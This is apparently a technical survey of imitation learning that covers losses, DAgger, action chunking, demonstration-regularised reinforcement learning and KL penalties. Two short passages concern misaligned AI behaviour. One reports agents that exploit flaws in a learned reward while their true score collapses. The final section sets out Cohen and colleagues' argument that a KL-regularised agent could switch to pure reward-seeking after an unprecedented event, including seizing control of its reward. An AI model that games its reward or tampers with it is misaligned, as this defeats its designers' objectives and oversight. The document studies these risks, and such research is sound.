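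In one experiment, a small language model added 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The expert made a mistake with probability 0.2 at each step, and after the first mistake all its later outputs were random. The new method reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning learned nothing after more than a million expert interactions. This setup is hard on cloning, because an expert who recovered from mistakes would leave more useful demonstrations. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which also queries the expert on the learner's outputs, failed as well. It samples those outputs at random, whereas the new method always takes the learner's most probable one, so the choice of which outputs to label also matters.

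### When no candidate matches the expert

An infinite penalty for missing a rare action helps only if some candidate policy includes that action. Suppose the learner has two candidates. One drives exactly like the operator, except that it never brakes hard, and the other chooses actions at random. If the operator brakes hard in one run in 10,000, the first candidate is almost perfect. But a single hard stop in the data makes its log loss infinite, so training selects the random policy.

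Rohatgi and colleagues studied policy classes that don't contain the expert's policy, as when a small network imitates a large one. They compared D² for the learned policy with D² for the best policy in the class. With log loss, the ratio of the first to the second can be arbitrarily large. If the expert never takes an action more than W times as often as any candidate does, the ratio is at most about (H ln W)/δ with probability 1 − δ, where H is the horizon. When H is 1,000, the learned policy can still be far from the expert even if the best policy in the class is very close to the expert.

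They offer two repairs. If the expert is a program that reports its probabilities, the designer can replace π(a* | s) in the log loss with

(1 − λ)π(a* | s) + λπ*(a* | s)

where π* is the expert's policy and λ is a small number. The loss can then no longer become infinite. The second repair is to train several policies on separate parts of the data and choose between them on held-out runs, which removes the factor of 1/δ. Neither repair removes the factor of H.

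Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can remove it in general, even with unlimited data. The proof covers classes with a separate policy for each step and also applies to some interactive methods. But in the task they constructed, the best policy's distance from the expert is exponentially small, so the result doesn't show how much damage a larger mismatch would do.

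A method called the ρ-estimator avoids the growth with H. It compares the probabilities that two policies give to a whole run and converts their ratio into a score between −1 and 1. One strange demonstration can therefore change the total only slightly, but it can make a log loss infinite. Training has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to the ρ-estimator's guarantee for a simple class of models.

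### Imitating values instead of actions

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still represent how good each action is. Suppose the operator chooses which side to pass each bicycle on according to an arbitrary habit, although both sides are equally good. The learner would have to learn this habit to copy the operator, but it can earn the same reward by knowing only that passing on either side is better than stopping.

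Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use this difference in a method called OVI. The learner has a class of functions Q(s, a), one of which gives the expert's true Q-values, but it never observes rewards. The total shortfall in reward equals the sum, over the steps of the learner's own runs, of the average gap

Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)

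calculated with the true Q-values. OVI does not know which function is true, so it searches for the one that makes the gap largest and shifts the policy towards the actions that this function rates highly. If repeating this makes even the largest gap small, the true gap must be small too. OVI trains the first step this way, runs the result to find states for the second step, and continues to the end of the task. In effect, the program chooses the deviation penalty from a class of functions, so the designer does not have to fix it.

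Interaction is essential here. If the operator always passes left but both sides have the same value, a policy based on values alone may pass right half the time. It then reaches states that no demonstration covers, where different candidate functions may result in different actions. Viano and colleagues proved that, in a two-step example, the shortfall of such a policy is at least 0.25 however many demonstrations it has. They also proved that knowing the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because the rewards do not show which actions lead to rewarding states.

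Experiments in four simple control environments, including CartPole and Acrobot, compared OVI with behaviour cloning, DAgger and an earlier value-based method. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' hidden layers had between 2 and 64 units. With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger performed well in all four environments. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer. In a separate artificial task, OVI's reward approached the expert's, but the distribution of its runs stayed just as far from the expert's.

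The guarantee's basic bound on the number of expert queries grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 32. A variant reduces this growth to the third power but does not reduce the number of learner runs. The method in the theorem trains a separate policy for each step, whereas the experiments used a single policy as an approximation. Whether OVI works for large models is an open question.

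### What each choice needs and promises

| Training method | Main requirements | Guarantee, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with indicator or hinge loss | Loss of ε per step on the expert's states | Extra cost at most H²ε |
| DAgger with the same losses | Expert answers in the learner's states, cheap recovery | Extra cost at most uHε |
| Cloning with log loss | Expert in the policy class, shared parameters | Shortfall of R ln\|Π\|/n, or R√(ln\|Π\|/n) if the expert varies |
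| STAGGER | Deterministic expert in the policy class, answers for single states, cheap recovery | Shortfall of uH ln\|Π\|/N |
| ρ-estimator | Demonstrations and impractical amounts of computation | D² close to that of the best policy in the class |
| OVI | Expert's Q-values in the function class, expert answers | Any chosen shortfall, with a number of queries that grows as a power of H |

Log loss is the best default for discrete actions, because it needs only demonstrations and has the strongest guarantee when the policy class contains the expert. The designer should total the held-out loss over each run as well as averaging it per step, because an average of only 0.001 adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps. At that total, a policy that samples its actions would match a deterministic expert throughout a typical run only about 37% of the time. If a larger network or more demonstrations do not reduce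 the total, the policy class may not contain the expert, or the expert may act differently in the same state. If the expert's mistakes are keeping the total high, or if errors are easy to recover from, asking the expert what to do in states the learner reaches is likely to help more than collecting more demonstrations.

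## Choosing a loss for continuous actions

Steering angles, wheel speeds and the joint positions of a robot arm are continuous, so a policy cannot list every possible action and give each one a probability. Instead, the policy usually outputs the numbers directly and is trained on squared error. This can fail because the expert's actions vary, or because small errors grow as the robot moves. Changing the loss helps with varied actions but does much less to stop errors from growing.

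### Averaging two good actions

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and half the demonstrations steer to −1 (left) and half to +1 (right). If the policy outputs a, its expected squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

If an expert avoids an obstacle by steering left (a = −1) or right (a = +1) equally often, the expected squared error is lowest at a = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. The error is 1 there and 2 at either of the expert's own actions. The expected absolute error is 1 for every a from −1 to +1, so minimising it can also give 0. If 60% of the demonstrations steer right, squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.2, which still hits the obstacle, while absolute error is lowest at the median, +1. But when an action consists of several numbers, such as steering and speed, taking the median of each can produce an action that no expert took.

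Flow matching trains a policy to produce a range of actions instead of one. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write out the loss. For each recorded action a, the training program draws random noise z from a bell curve and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the action and the noise into a point

x = ta + (1 − t)z

The network b receives x, t and the state s, and the loss is

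‖b(x, t, s) − (a − z)‖²

The difference a − z is the velocity that carries z to a in a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1. To act, the policy draws fresh noise, moves it along the predicted velocities in small steps (nine in most of the experiments), and uses the end point as the action.

This is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average, as *MARS Policy* (2026) points out. But the average covers only the pairs of noise and action that pass through the same point at the same time, and later points depend more on the action. In the obstacle example, a point at 0.5 halfway through came from a demonstration of +1 with probability 0.88. The average action behind it is 0.76, so the velocity there points right. Noise that starts to the right of 0 ends at +1 and noise to the left ends at −1, so the policy steers each way half the time.

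Diffusion policies also use squared error. The training program adds noise of varying strength to recorded actions, and the network learns to predict that noise so that the policy can remove it step by step.

Both losses measure errors in the intermediate predictions, not the distance between the final action and the expert's, and they stay above zero even for a perfect policy. In the example, the flow-matching network receives only noise at t = 0, which contains no information about whether the action is −1 or +1, so its lowest possible loss there is 1. Like log loss, both losses also don't account for harm, so if one demonstration in ten clips the obstacle, a perfectly trained policy clips it one time in ten.

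*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothness limits how well a policy that generates actions from noise can keep distinct actions apart. If the final action changes at most five times as fast as the starting noise, moving from −1 (left) to +1 (right) takes a stretch of noise 0.4 wide. When left and right are equally likely, about 16% of the policy's actions then fall between the two. A policy can also waver if it chooses afresh at every step. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic diffusion policy for city driving could represent both left and right turns but drove inconsistently, so its designers added an ordinary regression loss during training.

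### How much averaging matters on robot benchmarks

Averaging explains little of the success of these policies on standard tests. Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. The table gives success rates (%) for a large pretrained robot model after further training, on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark.

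| Loss | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Absolute error | 95.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 62.4 |
| Flow matching | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
| Two-step regression | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

When Pan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled actions from the flow policies at every step, success on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, fell only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would have ruined the policies if they had been choosing between distinct actions. The researchers also retrained both kinds of policy on demonstrations from an expert that always acts the same way in the same state. Flow matching still led on Tool-Hang, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human demonstrations. Their explanation is that camera images and joint readings contain so many numbers that two demonstrations rarely show different actions in nearly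 the same state.

The policy in the last row of the table is designed to isolate what does help. The network predicts the action once from the state alone, and again from the state plus a slightly noisy copy of the recorded action. Both predictions are trained with squared error, and when the policy runs, the second refines the first. This policy is deterministic and is not trained to model a distribution, yet it performed about as well as flow matching. All the methods had similar validation losses, so the advantage must come from how the policies behave away from the expert's states.

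Averaging can still do harm despite these results, because the benchmarks don't have many similar states with opposite actions. A delivery robot that often meets parked bicycles has many such states.

### Feedback and the growth of errors

Suppose each step multiplies the robot's existing deviation from the expert's path by a fixed factor and adds a new error of 0.01.

| Factor per step | Deviation after 30 steps | After 60 steps |
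|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 11.8 | 2,817 |

If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9, old errors fade and the total levels off. If the factor is 1.2, the total grows exponentially, much faster than the quadratic bound for discrete actions. More accurate training then helps very little, because halving the error per step delays reaching any given deviation by only about four steps.

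The factor by which a deviation is multiplied at each step depends on both the robot and the policy. Suppose the factor is 0.9 without steering. An expert who steers back by half the deviation lowers it to 0.4, while a learned policy that steers the wrong way by 0.3 of the deviation raises it to 1.2, so the deviation grows. If the expert never leaves the path, the deviation is zero in every recorded state. The two policies steer identically in those states, so any loss computed there has the same value for both.

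### Exponential error in stable systems

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in tasks that look easy. In the paper's setting, the expert and the system are smooth and deterministic, and the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially with or without the expert in control. The learner has n demonstrations, does not know how the system responds to actions, and cannot test actions on it. Its policy must be simple, meaning that each action is a smooth function of the current state alone, plus any random noise, which must have the same distribution in every state.

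They constructed a family of such tasks in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about εₙ, a number that shrinks as n grows. But for every training method that produces simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

min(1.05^H × εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where L limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state and M limits how sharply that relationship bends. The factor 1.05^H is about 4 for 30 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The result does not depend on the loss. It also covers reinforcement learning from recorded data and methods that infer the expert's reward, as long as they do not interact with the system.

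The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. These contain no sideways deviations, so they don't show how the expert would respond to one. Let k be the learner's sideways response. If the learner copies the expert in every other direction, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by 1.25 + k in one system and by −0.94 + k in the other. (A negative factor moves the robot to the opposite side.) To keep deviations from growing, k must be between −2.25 and −0.25 in the first system and between −0.06 and 1.94 in the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise gives a factor of about 1.09 in magnitude in each system, which multiplies the size of a deviation by 15 over 30 steps.

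Yet both systems are stable if the policy does nothing. The first is stable because of a link between sideways motion and motion in another direction, and the expert's demonstrated actions cancel this link. Copying the expert therefore removes the system's natural stability, and the demonstrations do not show what should replace it. Doing nothing would be safe but would not imitate the expert, and for a smooth policy that failure results in an error of at least about 1/(ML²). The first sideways push comes from a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve that n demonstrations cannot determine exactly.

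This worst case depends on the learner not knowing the system. A designer with an accurate model could consider only policies that keep the system stable. The extra cost would then be at most a constant times the training error.

Simchowitz and colleagues turned the construction into a benchmark with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. Squared-error cloning drifted further and further, and it performed worse in use as training went on, even as its validation loss fell. Diffusion policies did better, especially those that committed to four or eight actions at a time. By the end of the runs, random actions had produced less sideways drift, the only thing the benchmark measures, than every learned policy. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up because the system is stable when left alone. This result shows how harmful the learned feedback was,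 not that random actions imitate the expert well.

A simpler example shows how a more complex policy can stop a deviation from growing. Suppose the deviation doubles at each step and either always switches sides or never does, and the same policy must handle both cases. Any fixed response proportional to the deviation makes one of the two cases worse. A policy that pushes left and right on alternate steps, each time by exactly twice the deviation, cancels it within two steps in either case. Choosing the direction at random also works most of the time, although a run of wrong choices makes the deviation much larger. Diffusion policies can randomise differently in different states, which may be why they did better, but the experiment does not establish this.

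### Committing to several actions

Action chunking means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can stop deviations from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. If only the first action of each chunk in the steering example responds to the deviation, that action multiplies the deviation by 1.2, and each later action lets it shrink to 0.9 of its size. A chunk of two actions still enlarges the deviation by 8%, but a chunk of three reduces it by 3% and a chunk of eight by 43%.

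Under certain assumptions, the total squared deviation over a run is at most a constant times the training error, regardless of task length. The policy must both predict and carry out chunks of actions. On Tool-Hang, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, but predicting longer chunks and using only the first action did not.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to the position the policy outputs. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, does not meet it, and chunking (committing to several actions at a time) performed very badly there. Chunking also delays reactions. If a delivery robot takes ten actions a second and commits to eight at a time, it can take up to 0.8 seconds to respond when a child steps out.

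### Log loss and binned actions

Log loss removes most of the dependence on the horizon for discrete actions, but that guarantee relies on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly in most runs. With continuous actions, a policy that steers 20.001 degrees when the expert steers 20 has a 0-1 loss of 1. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which n noise-free samples are enough to learn an expert's action to within about 1/n, yet the expected 0-1 loss is 1 for every n.

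Log loss has a related problem, because a policy over continuous actions gives each action a probability density, which has no upper limit. If the policy is a bell curve centred exactly on the expert's action, its log loss is −1.4 with a width of 0.1 and −6.0 with a width of 0.001. The loss keeps falling without limit as the curve narrows. Wang and Yang (2026) note in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* that a smooth density cannot substitute for a deterministic expert. The Hellinger distance D² between the two stays at its maximum of 2, however narrow the curve is. Fixing the width stops the loss from falling without limit, but it also makes log loss a constant multiple of squared error plus another constant, so the averaging problem returns.

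Action quantisation makes the actions discrete by dividing the steering range into bins. The policy gives each bin a probability, and training uses ordinary log loss. In use, the robot picks a bin and steers to its centre. Left and right get separate bins, so the policy does not average them. But the robot carries out rounded actions, while the demonstrations record the results of unrounded ones, and more data does not remove this mismatch.

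Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the mismatch need not grow exponentially. For an expert whose actions vary, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

H√(ln|Π|/n) + H²ε

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the average rounding error. The first term matches the earlier result for discrete actions. The second can be large. If ε is 0.001 and each step earns at most 1, it is 10 for a 100-step task and 1,000 for a 1,000-step task, which is all the reward that the longer task can earn. Keeping it constant while the task becomes ten times as long requires bins a hundred times finer.

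The result also requires that the effects of action errors fade exponentially, that the set of candidate policies includes the rounded expert, and that bin probabilities change only gradually with the state. The last condition means that a robot slightly off course usually takes an action it could also have taken on course, so its response does not amplify the deviation. A deterministic expert violates this condition, since a tiny change in state can move the steering angle into a different bin, whose probability then jumps from 0 to 1. Cao and Xie therefore use a weaker condition that ignores differences of a few bins for such experts. If the expert's steering also changes gradually enough with the state, the H² term disappears.

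Evenly spaced bins suit the weaker condition because they never move an action by more than a fixed amount. Quantisers that learn their own set of representative actions can fail badly. Cao and Xie constructed a stable task in which a learned quantiser has a small average rounding error on the expert's data, but the expert loses a constant share of the total reward when its actions are rounded. Even unlimited demonstrations would not help, because the rounding itself causes the failure.

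Cao and Xie also propose learning a model of how the system moves. The robot runs its policy inside the model from the real starting state, then carries out the resulting actions without observing the real state again. This reduces the rounding term to Hε, or 1 in the 1,000-step example, and removes the requirement that probabilities change gradually. However, the model has to stay accurate for the whole task, so they suggest using it over short stretches. They also prove that, in the worst case, methods that learn each step only from data up to that step cannot avoid an error of order Hε.

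### Demonstrations that include deviations

Action chunking and binning both rely on a system that settles down by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger negative result for systems that do not, such as a robot balancing on two wheels. For every method that learns only from the expert's runs, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's can grow like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even if the policy uses memory, randomness or abrupt changes. The example in the proof needs a state with many dimensions, about 40 for a 100-step task, but changing the loss or the policy does not prevent this growth.

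Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that plain cloning works if the demonstrations include expert states scattered smoothly in every direction around the usual path. To get a low squared error on such states, the policy must match the expert's corrections as well as its actions on the path. If the expert keeps the system stable and both policies are smooth, the performance gap between them grows only in proportion to the horizon, even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

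Careful experts rarely deviate this much, so Zhang and colleagues add the deviations deliberately. While the expert controls the robot, a program adds random noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but logs the action the expert intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers. Training on a mixture of noisy and ordinary runs keeps the total squared deviation at most proportional to the horizon times the training error. On HalfCheetah, this performed about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated rounds of expert advice. Logging the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed very badly.

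Larger noise worked better, up to a limit, but only a little is safe for a delivery robot beside a busy road. The designer can collect noisier runs in an empty car park or a simulator, provided the robot responds there as it does on the street. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose without moving the van off course.

Before changing the loss, a designer should check whether the recordings contain nearly identical states with clearly different actions. If there are many, flow matching, diffusion or log loss on binned actions is worth trying. If the recorded actions agree and the robot still drifts when running its own policy, another loss is unlikely to help. If the robot settles without feedback, short action chunks are the easiest remedy. If it does not settle, the designer needs demonstrations of recovery.

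## Combining a demonstration loss with reward

A policy that copies an expert perfectly does only as well as the expert. Reinforcement learning can do better because it trains on reward, a number that measures how well each step went, such as points in a game or minutes saved on a delivery. But a learner that starts from scratch can perform badly for millions of steps, which is unacceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement. Many designers therefore train on both demonstrations and reward, and have to decide how much weight to give each when they conflict.

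### Why untried actions look good

Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q-values, the total future reward of each action in each state. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the action brought, s′ is the state it led to, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

Suppose the operator passed every bicycle in the log on the left, which is worth 2. The network also outputs a value for passing on the right, which nobody tried, and its estimate is 5. The maximum is therefore 5, so with γ = 0.99 the target for the step before the bicycle is 4.95 instead of 1.98. The target for the step before that is 4.90, and the error spreads back through the whole trip. A robot that was free to act would soon pass a bicycle on the right and correct the estimate, but a robot learning only from the log can't. The errors also don't average out,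 because with many untried actions the maximum selects whichever estimate is most inflated.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, kept these values down by applying the structured-margin loss to Q-values, with a constant penalty of 0.8 for every action except the expert's. In the example, the loss lowers the value of passing on the right to 1.2 or less, so the maximum returns to 2 and the earlier target to 1.98. The log still contains no evidence about passing on the right, so the loss only replaces an arbitrary guess with a cautious one.

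A margin on Q-values differs from a margin on ordinary scores because Q-values are measured in units of reward. Ordinary scores can grow until they satisfy any margin, but the Q-learning loss ties Q-values to actual rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore makes a margin of 0.8 ten times smaller relative to the Q-values. The margin is also often larger than the true difference in value between the expert's action and another action. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that only delays a reward of 10 by one step is worth 0.1 less than the expert's, but the margin requires a difference of at least 0.8.

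### Four losses and two phases

The method, known as DQfD, minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The one-step Q-learning loss, which is the squared difference between a Q-value and its target (weight 1).
- A ten-step version, whose target adds up ten recorded rewards before using a Q-value (weight 1).
- The margin loss (weight 1).
- The sum of the squared network weights, which limits overfitting (weight 0.00001).

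The ten-step loss carries a reward back to earlier states faster than a one-step loss. The Q-learning losses matter even while the agent is only imitating, because the margin loss ranks the actions within each state but does not connect the values of successive states. With the margin loss alone, the agent would start learning from reward with inconsistent value estimates.

Training begins with 750,000 updates on demonstrations alone. The agent then starts to act and stores its own experience, overwriting the oldest when the memory is full, but it keeps the demonstrations permanently and samples them more often. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, because the agent's own data contains no expert action and a margin there would raise the value of whatever the agent had just done, good or bad.

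Kim and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with reward data in 2013, and Piot, Geist and Pietquin had published the margin loss on Q-values in 2014. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues note in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) that these methods relied on hand-crafted features and were not applied to large problems. According to Hester and colleagues, Piot's group found in a second 2014 paper that adding a Q-learning loss improves imitation even without rewards.

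### Results on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues chose 42 Atari games at random. One person played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They compared DQfD with a strong Q-learning agent that had no demonstrations and with pure imitation using log loss. They averaged four training runs of each.

DQfD scored higher than the reward-only agent over the first million steps in 41 games, and the reward-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat pure imitation in 39 games and the best human demonstration in 14. It set a new record for deep reinforcement learning in 11 games.

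The table gives average scores over each agent's best three million steps.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | Reward only | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Pong | 0 | −20 | 17 | 11 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are rare. An agent acting almost at random in Montezuma's Revenge hardly ever scores a point, so it has almost nothing to learn from. In other games, demonstrations mostly gave the agent a faster start. The reward-only agent's best performance was higher than that of the agent with demonstrations in 22 of the 42 games.

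Hester and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual losses on only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, both games where DQfD set record scores. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance almost as much. Two older methods that put demonstrations in the agent's memory, but had no loss for imitating them, did far worse than DQfD.

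The direct successor weakened the case for the margin loss. Pohlen and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game at once, skipped the separate first phase, and filled a quarter of every training batch with demonstrations. They applied the margin loss only to the single best demonstration of each game. With a larger network, this agent beat an average human in 40 of the 42 games, and with the standard network it scored 29,384 in Montezuma's Revenge. In tests on six games, removing the margin loss made no significant difference, but removing the demonstrations badly hurt performance in the games with rare rewards. The demonstrations therefore helped mainly through their recorded rewards, which showed the agent where to find points. Pohlen and colleagues suspect that the margin loss mattered little because they applied it to so few states.

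### Correcting one rival or several

The margin loss stayed in use longer in robotics, where a robot may choose among thousands of positions. Suppose the expert's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and three other actions have Q-values of 1.9, 1.5 and 0.5. Adding the margin of 0.8 raises those three to 2.7, 2.3 and 1.3. The loss is 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7, and of the three, the update lowers only the first. The second also violates its margin, by 0.3, but can only be lowered in a later update.

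Wang, Kohler and Platt (2020), in *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces*, proposed a strict version that averages the violations of all the rivals within the margin. Here two rivals violate the margin, by 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.5. The update lowers both and doesn't change the third rival, which is 1.5 behind.

Log loss, often called cross-entropy in this setting, treats Q-values as softmax scores, so it keeps lowering the Q-values of all other actions relative to the expert's, however large the gap already is. This is harmless for ordinary scores but distorts Q-values. In Wang and colleagues' block-stacking tasks, a robot arm receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the structure, so no true Q-value is above 1. In the simpler version, the arm chooses one of 8,100 positions and one of 8 rotations. To give the expert's action a probability of 0.99 when the other 64,799 actions have equal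 Q-values, its Q-value would have to be 15.7 higher than theirs.

The results fit this explanation. With one network scoring every action, average reward over four tasks was 0.91 with the strict loss, 0.87 with log loss and 0.67 with the original margin loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot chose a position first and then a rotation. With fewer actions to compare at a time, average reward rose to 0.83 with the original margin loss and fell to 0.80 with log loss. They suspect that the distorted Q-values led to worse choices of position. The ranking of the losses can therefore differ when there are only a few actions. Hester and colleagues also found that log loss did worse than the margin loss in both games they tested.

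*Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (Hoang, Dinh and Nguyen, 2023) still used the strict loss for block building, with 1,048,576 possible actions. Using images from the demonstrations as intermediate goals reduced the number of expert actions needed by a factor of 4 to 20.

### When the pull should fade

The two kinds of loss conflict when the expert's action is not the best one. Suppose that in a demonstrated state the expert's action has a true value of 1.0 and another action has a true value of 1.5, and that training minimises the sum of a squared error for each Q-value and a margin loss with weight 1. The total is lowest when the expert's action has a Q-value of 1.5 and the better action has a Q-value of 1.0, so training reverses their order even though the rewards were measured correctly. In this setup, the policy prefers the better action only if it is worth at least 1 more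 than the expert's.

Lowering the weight of the margin loss reduces this bias proportionally. More experience of both actions in the same state also reduces it, because the margin loss does not apply to the agent's own data. But DQfD keeps sampling demonstrations, and in the hardest games it sampled them more often as training went on.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried gradually reducing the weight of the demonstration loss. Their agents did not receive the game score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a network learned a reward that predicted which clip the annotator would prefer. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that used the true score. The agents first imitated demonstrations and then trained with DQfD on the learned reward.

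Training on demonstrations and preferences together outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone produced no progress because none of the early clips showed behaviour worth preferring.

Enduro, a racing game, was the exception. The human expert averaged only 641 points, while agents trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600 and agents that also had demonstrations reached about 1,200. Gradually removing the margin loss raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so no single schedule suits all three games. A designer could instead keep the margin loss until the policy outscores the demonstrations in its own runs, which happened in Enduro but not in the other two games.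 Ibarz and colleagues did not report trying this.

A weak expert does not always hold the agent back. In 12 of Hester and colleagues' 42 games, the reward-only agent beat the best demonstration. DQfD scored higher than the reward-only agent in six of those games and lower in the other six. Even a poor demonstration shows where some of the rewards are, but it can omit the best strategy. In the Breakout demonstrations, the human never sent the ball through a tunnel behind the wall, and Ibarz and colleagues found that labelling clips of the human's play as preferable lowered the agent's score.

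The reward may be a less reliable guide than the demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward and trained new agents on it, the agents in three games exploited its flaws, and their predicted reward kept rising while their actual score collapsed. A designer who does not fully trust the reward therefore has a reason to keep some weight on the demonstration loss throughout training.

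### A penalty for leaving a trusted policy

The margin loss acts only in demonstrated states. A penalty on the KL divergence acts wherever the policy goes. It compares the policy π with a trusted policy π₀, whose behaviour the designer is willing to accept:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), summed over the actions

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if π ever takes an action that π₀ never takes, so this penalty is harshest on a policy that does things the expert would not. Log loss measures divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), and penalises a policy most for missing something the expert does.

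For a single decision, training maximises

Σ π(a)r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r(a) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a)e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*. This policy takes each action with probability proportional to its trusted probability times e^(reward/β).

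Suppose the trusted policy swerves into the road with probability 0.0001, and a fault in the reward function gives swerving 10 more reward than any other action. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of swerving by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained policy swerves 69% of the time. With β = 2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and it swerves 1.5% of the time. Keeping the probability of swerving to 0.1% requires β = 4.3. But the stronger penalty also suppresses useful learning. If the trusted policy chooses equally between two routes, and one earns 1 more reward, the trained policy takes the better route 73% of the time with β = 1 and only 56% with β = 4.3.

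No finite reward can make the learned policy take an action to which the trusted policy assigns zero probability. Other measures of distance lack this property. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so even under a tight limit, the learned policy could move all the probability it is allowed to onto an action that the trusted policy never takes.

In practice, the trusted policy is often a behaviour clone of the expert. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses this combination under the assumption that the expert is close to optimal, so its guarantees are of little use when the expert is poor. The method can also become unstable with continuous actions. If the clone's output is a bell curve with variance σ², a difference of d between the two policies' average actions adds d²/(2σ²) to the divergence. For a difference of 0.1, that is 0.5 when the variance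 is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. When *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reduced the clone's variance while holding its average actions fixed, the gradients exploded and returns fell. Log loss encourages a narrow curve when the expert's actions hardly vary, so the designer should set a minimum variance.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitator

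A clone is also only an estimate of the expert. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can fail as a result, and that more accurate imitation may not solve the problem.

Suppose the operator never swerves into the road. A careful imitator trained on a log of 10,000 encounters with bicycles may still give swerving a probability of 0.0001, because 10,000 examples are too few to rule it out. The imitation is excellent, with a KL(operator‖imitator) of only 0.0001. If a policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖operator) is infinite because the policy sometimes swerves and the operator never does. Staying close to the imitator therefore does not guarantee staying close to the operator, and optimising for reward can make swerving much more likely.

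Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. It assumes an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every pattern a computer program could produce, and more weight to shorter programs. Any hypothesis about how the operator drives can be extended with the clause "until the first flood, then do whatever maximises reward". Both versions make the same predictions before the first flood, so data from that period cannot distinguish them. If the clause adds 20 bits to the program, the extended version keeps at least 2^-20, or about one millionth, of the original's weight. When the flood comes, a policy can therefore switch permanently to maximising reward, and this adds about 14 nats to the total KL divergence, however long the policy continues.

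More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They conclude that only a tight limit on the divergence over the agent's whole lifetime would prevent near-maximal reward seeking, which they argue could include taking control of the reward.

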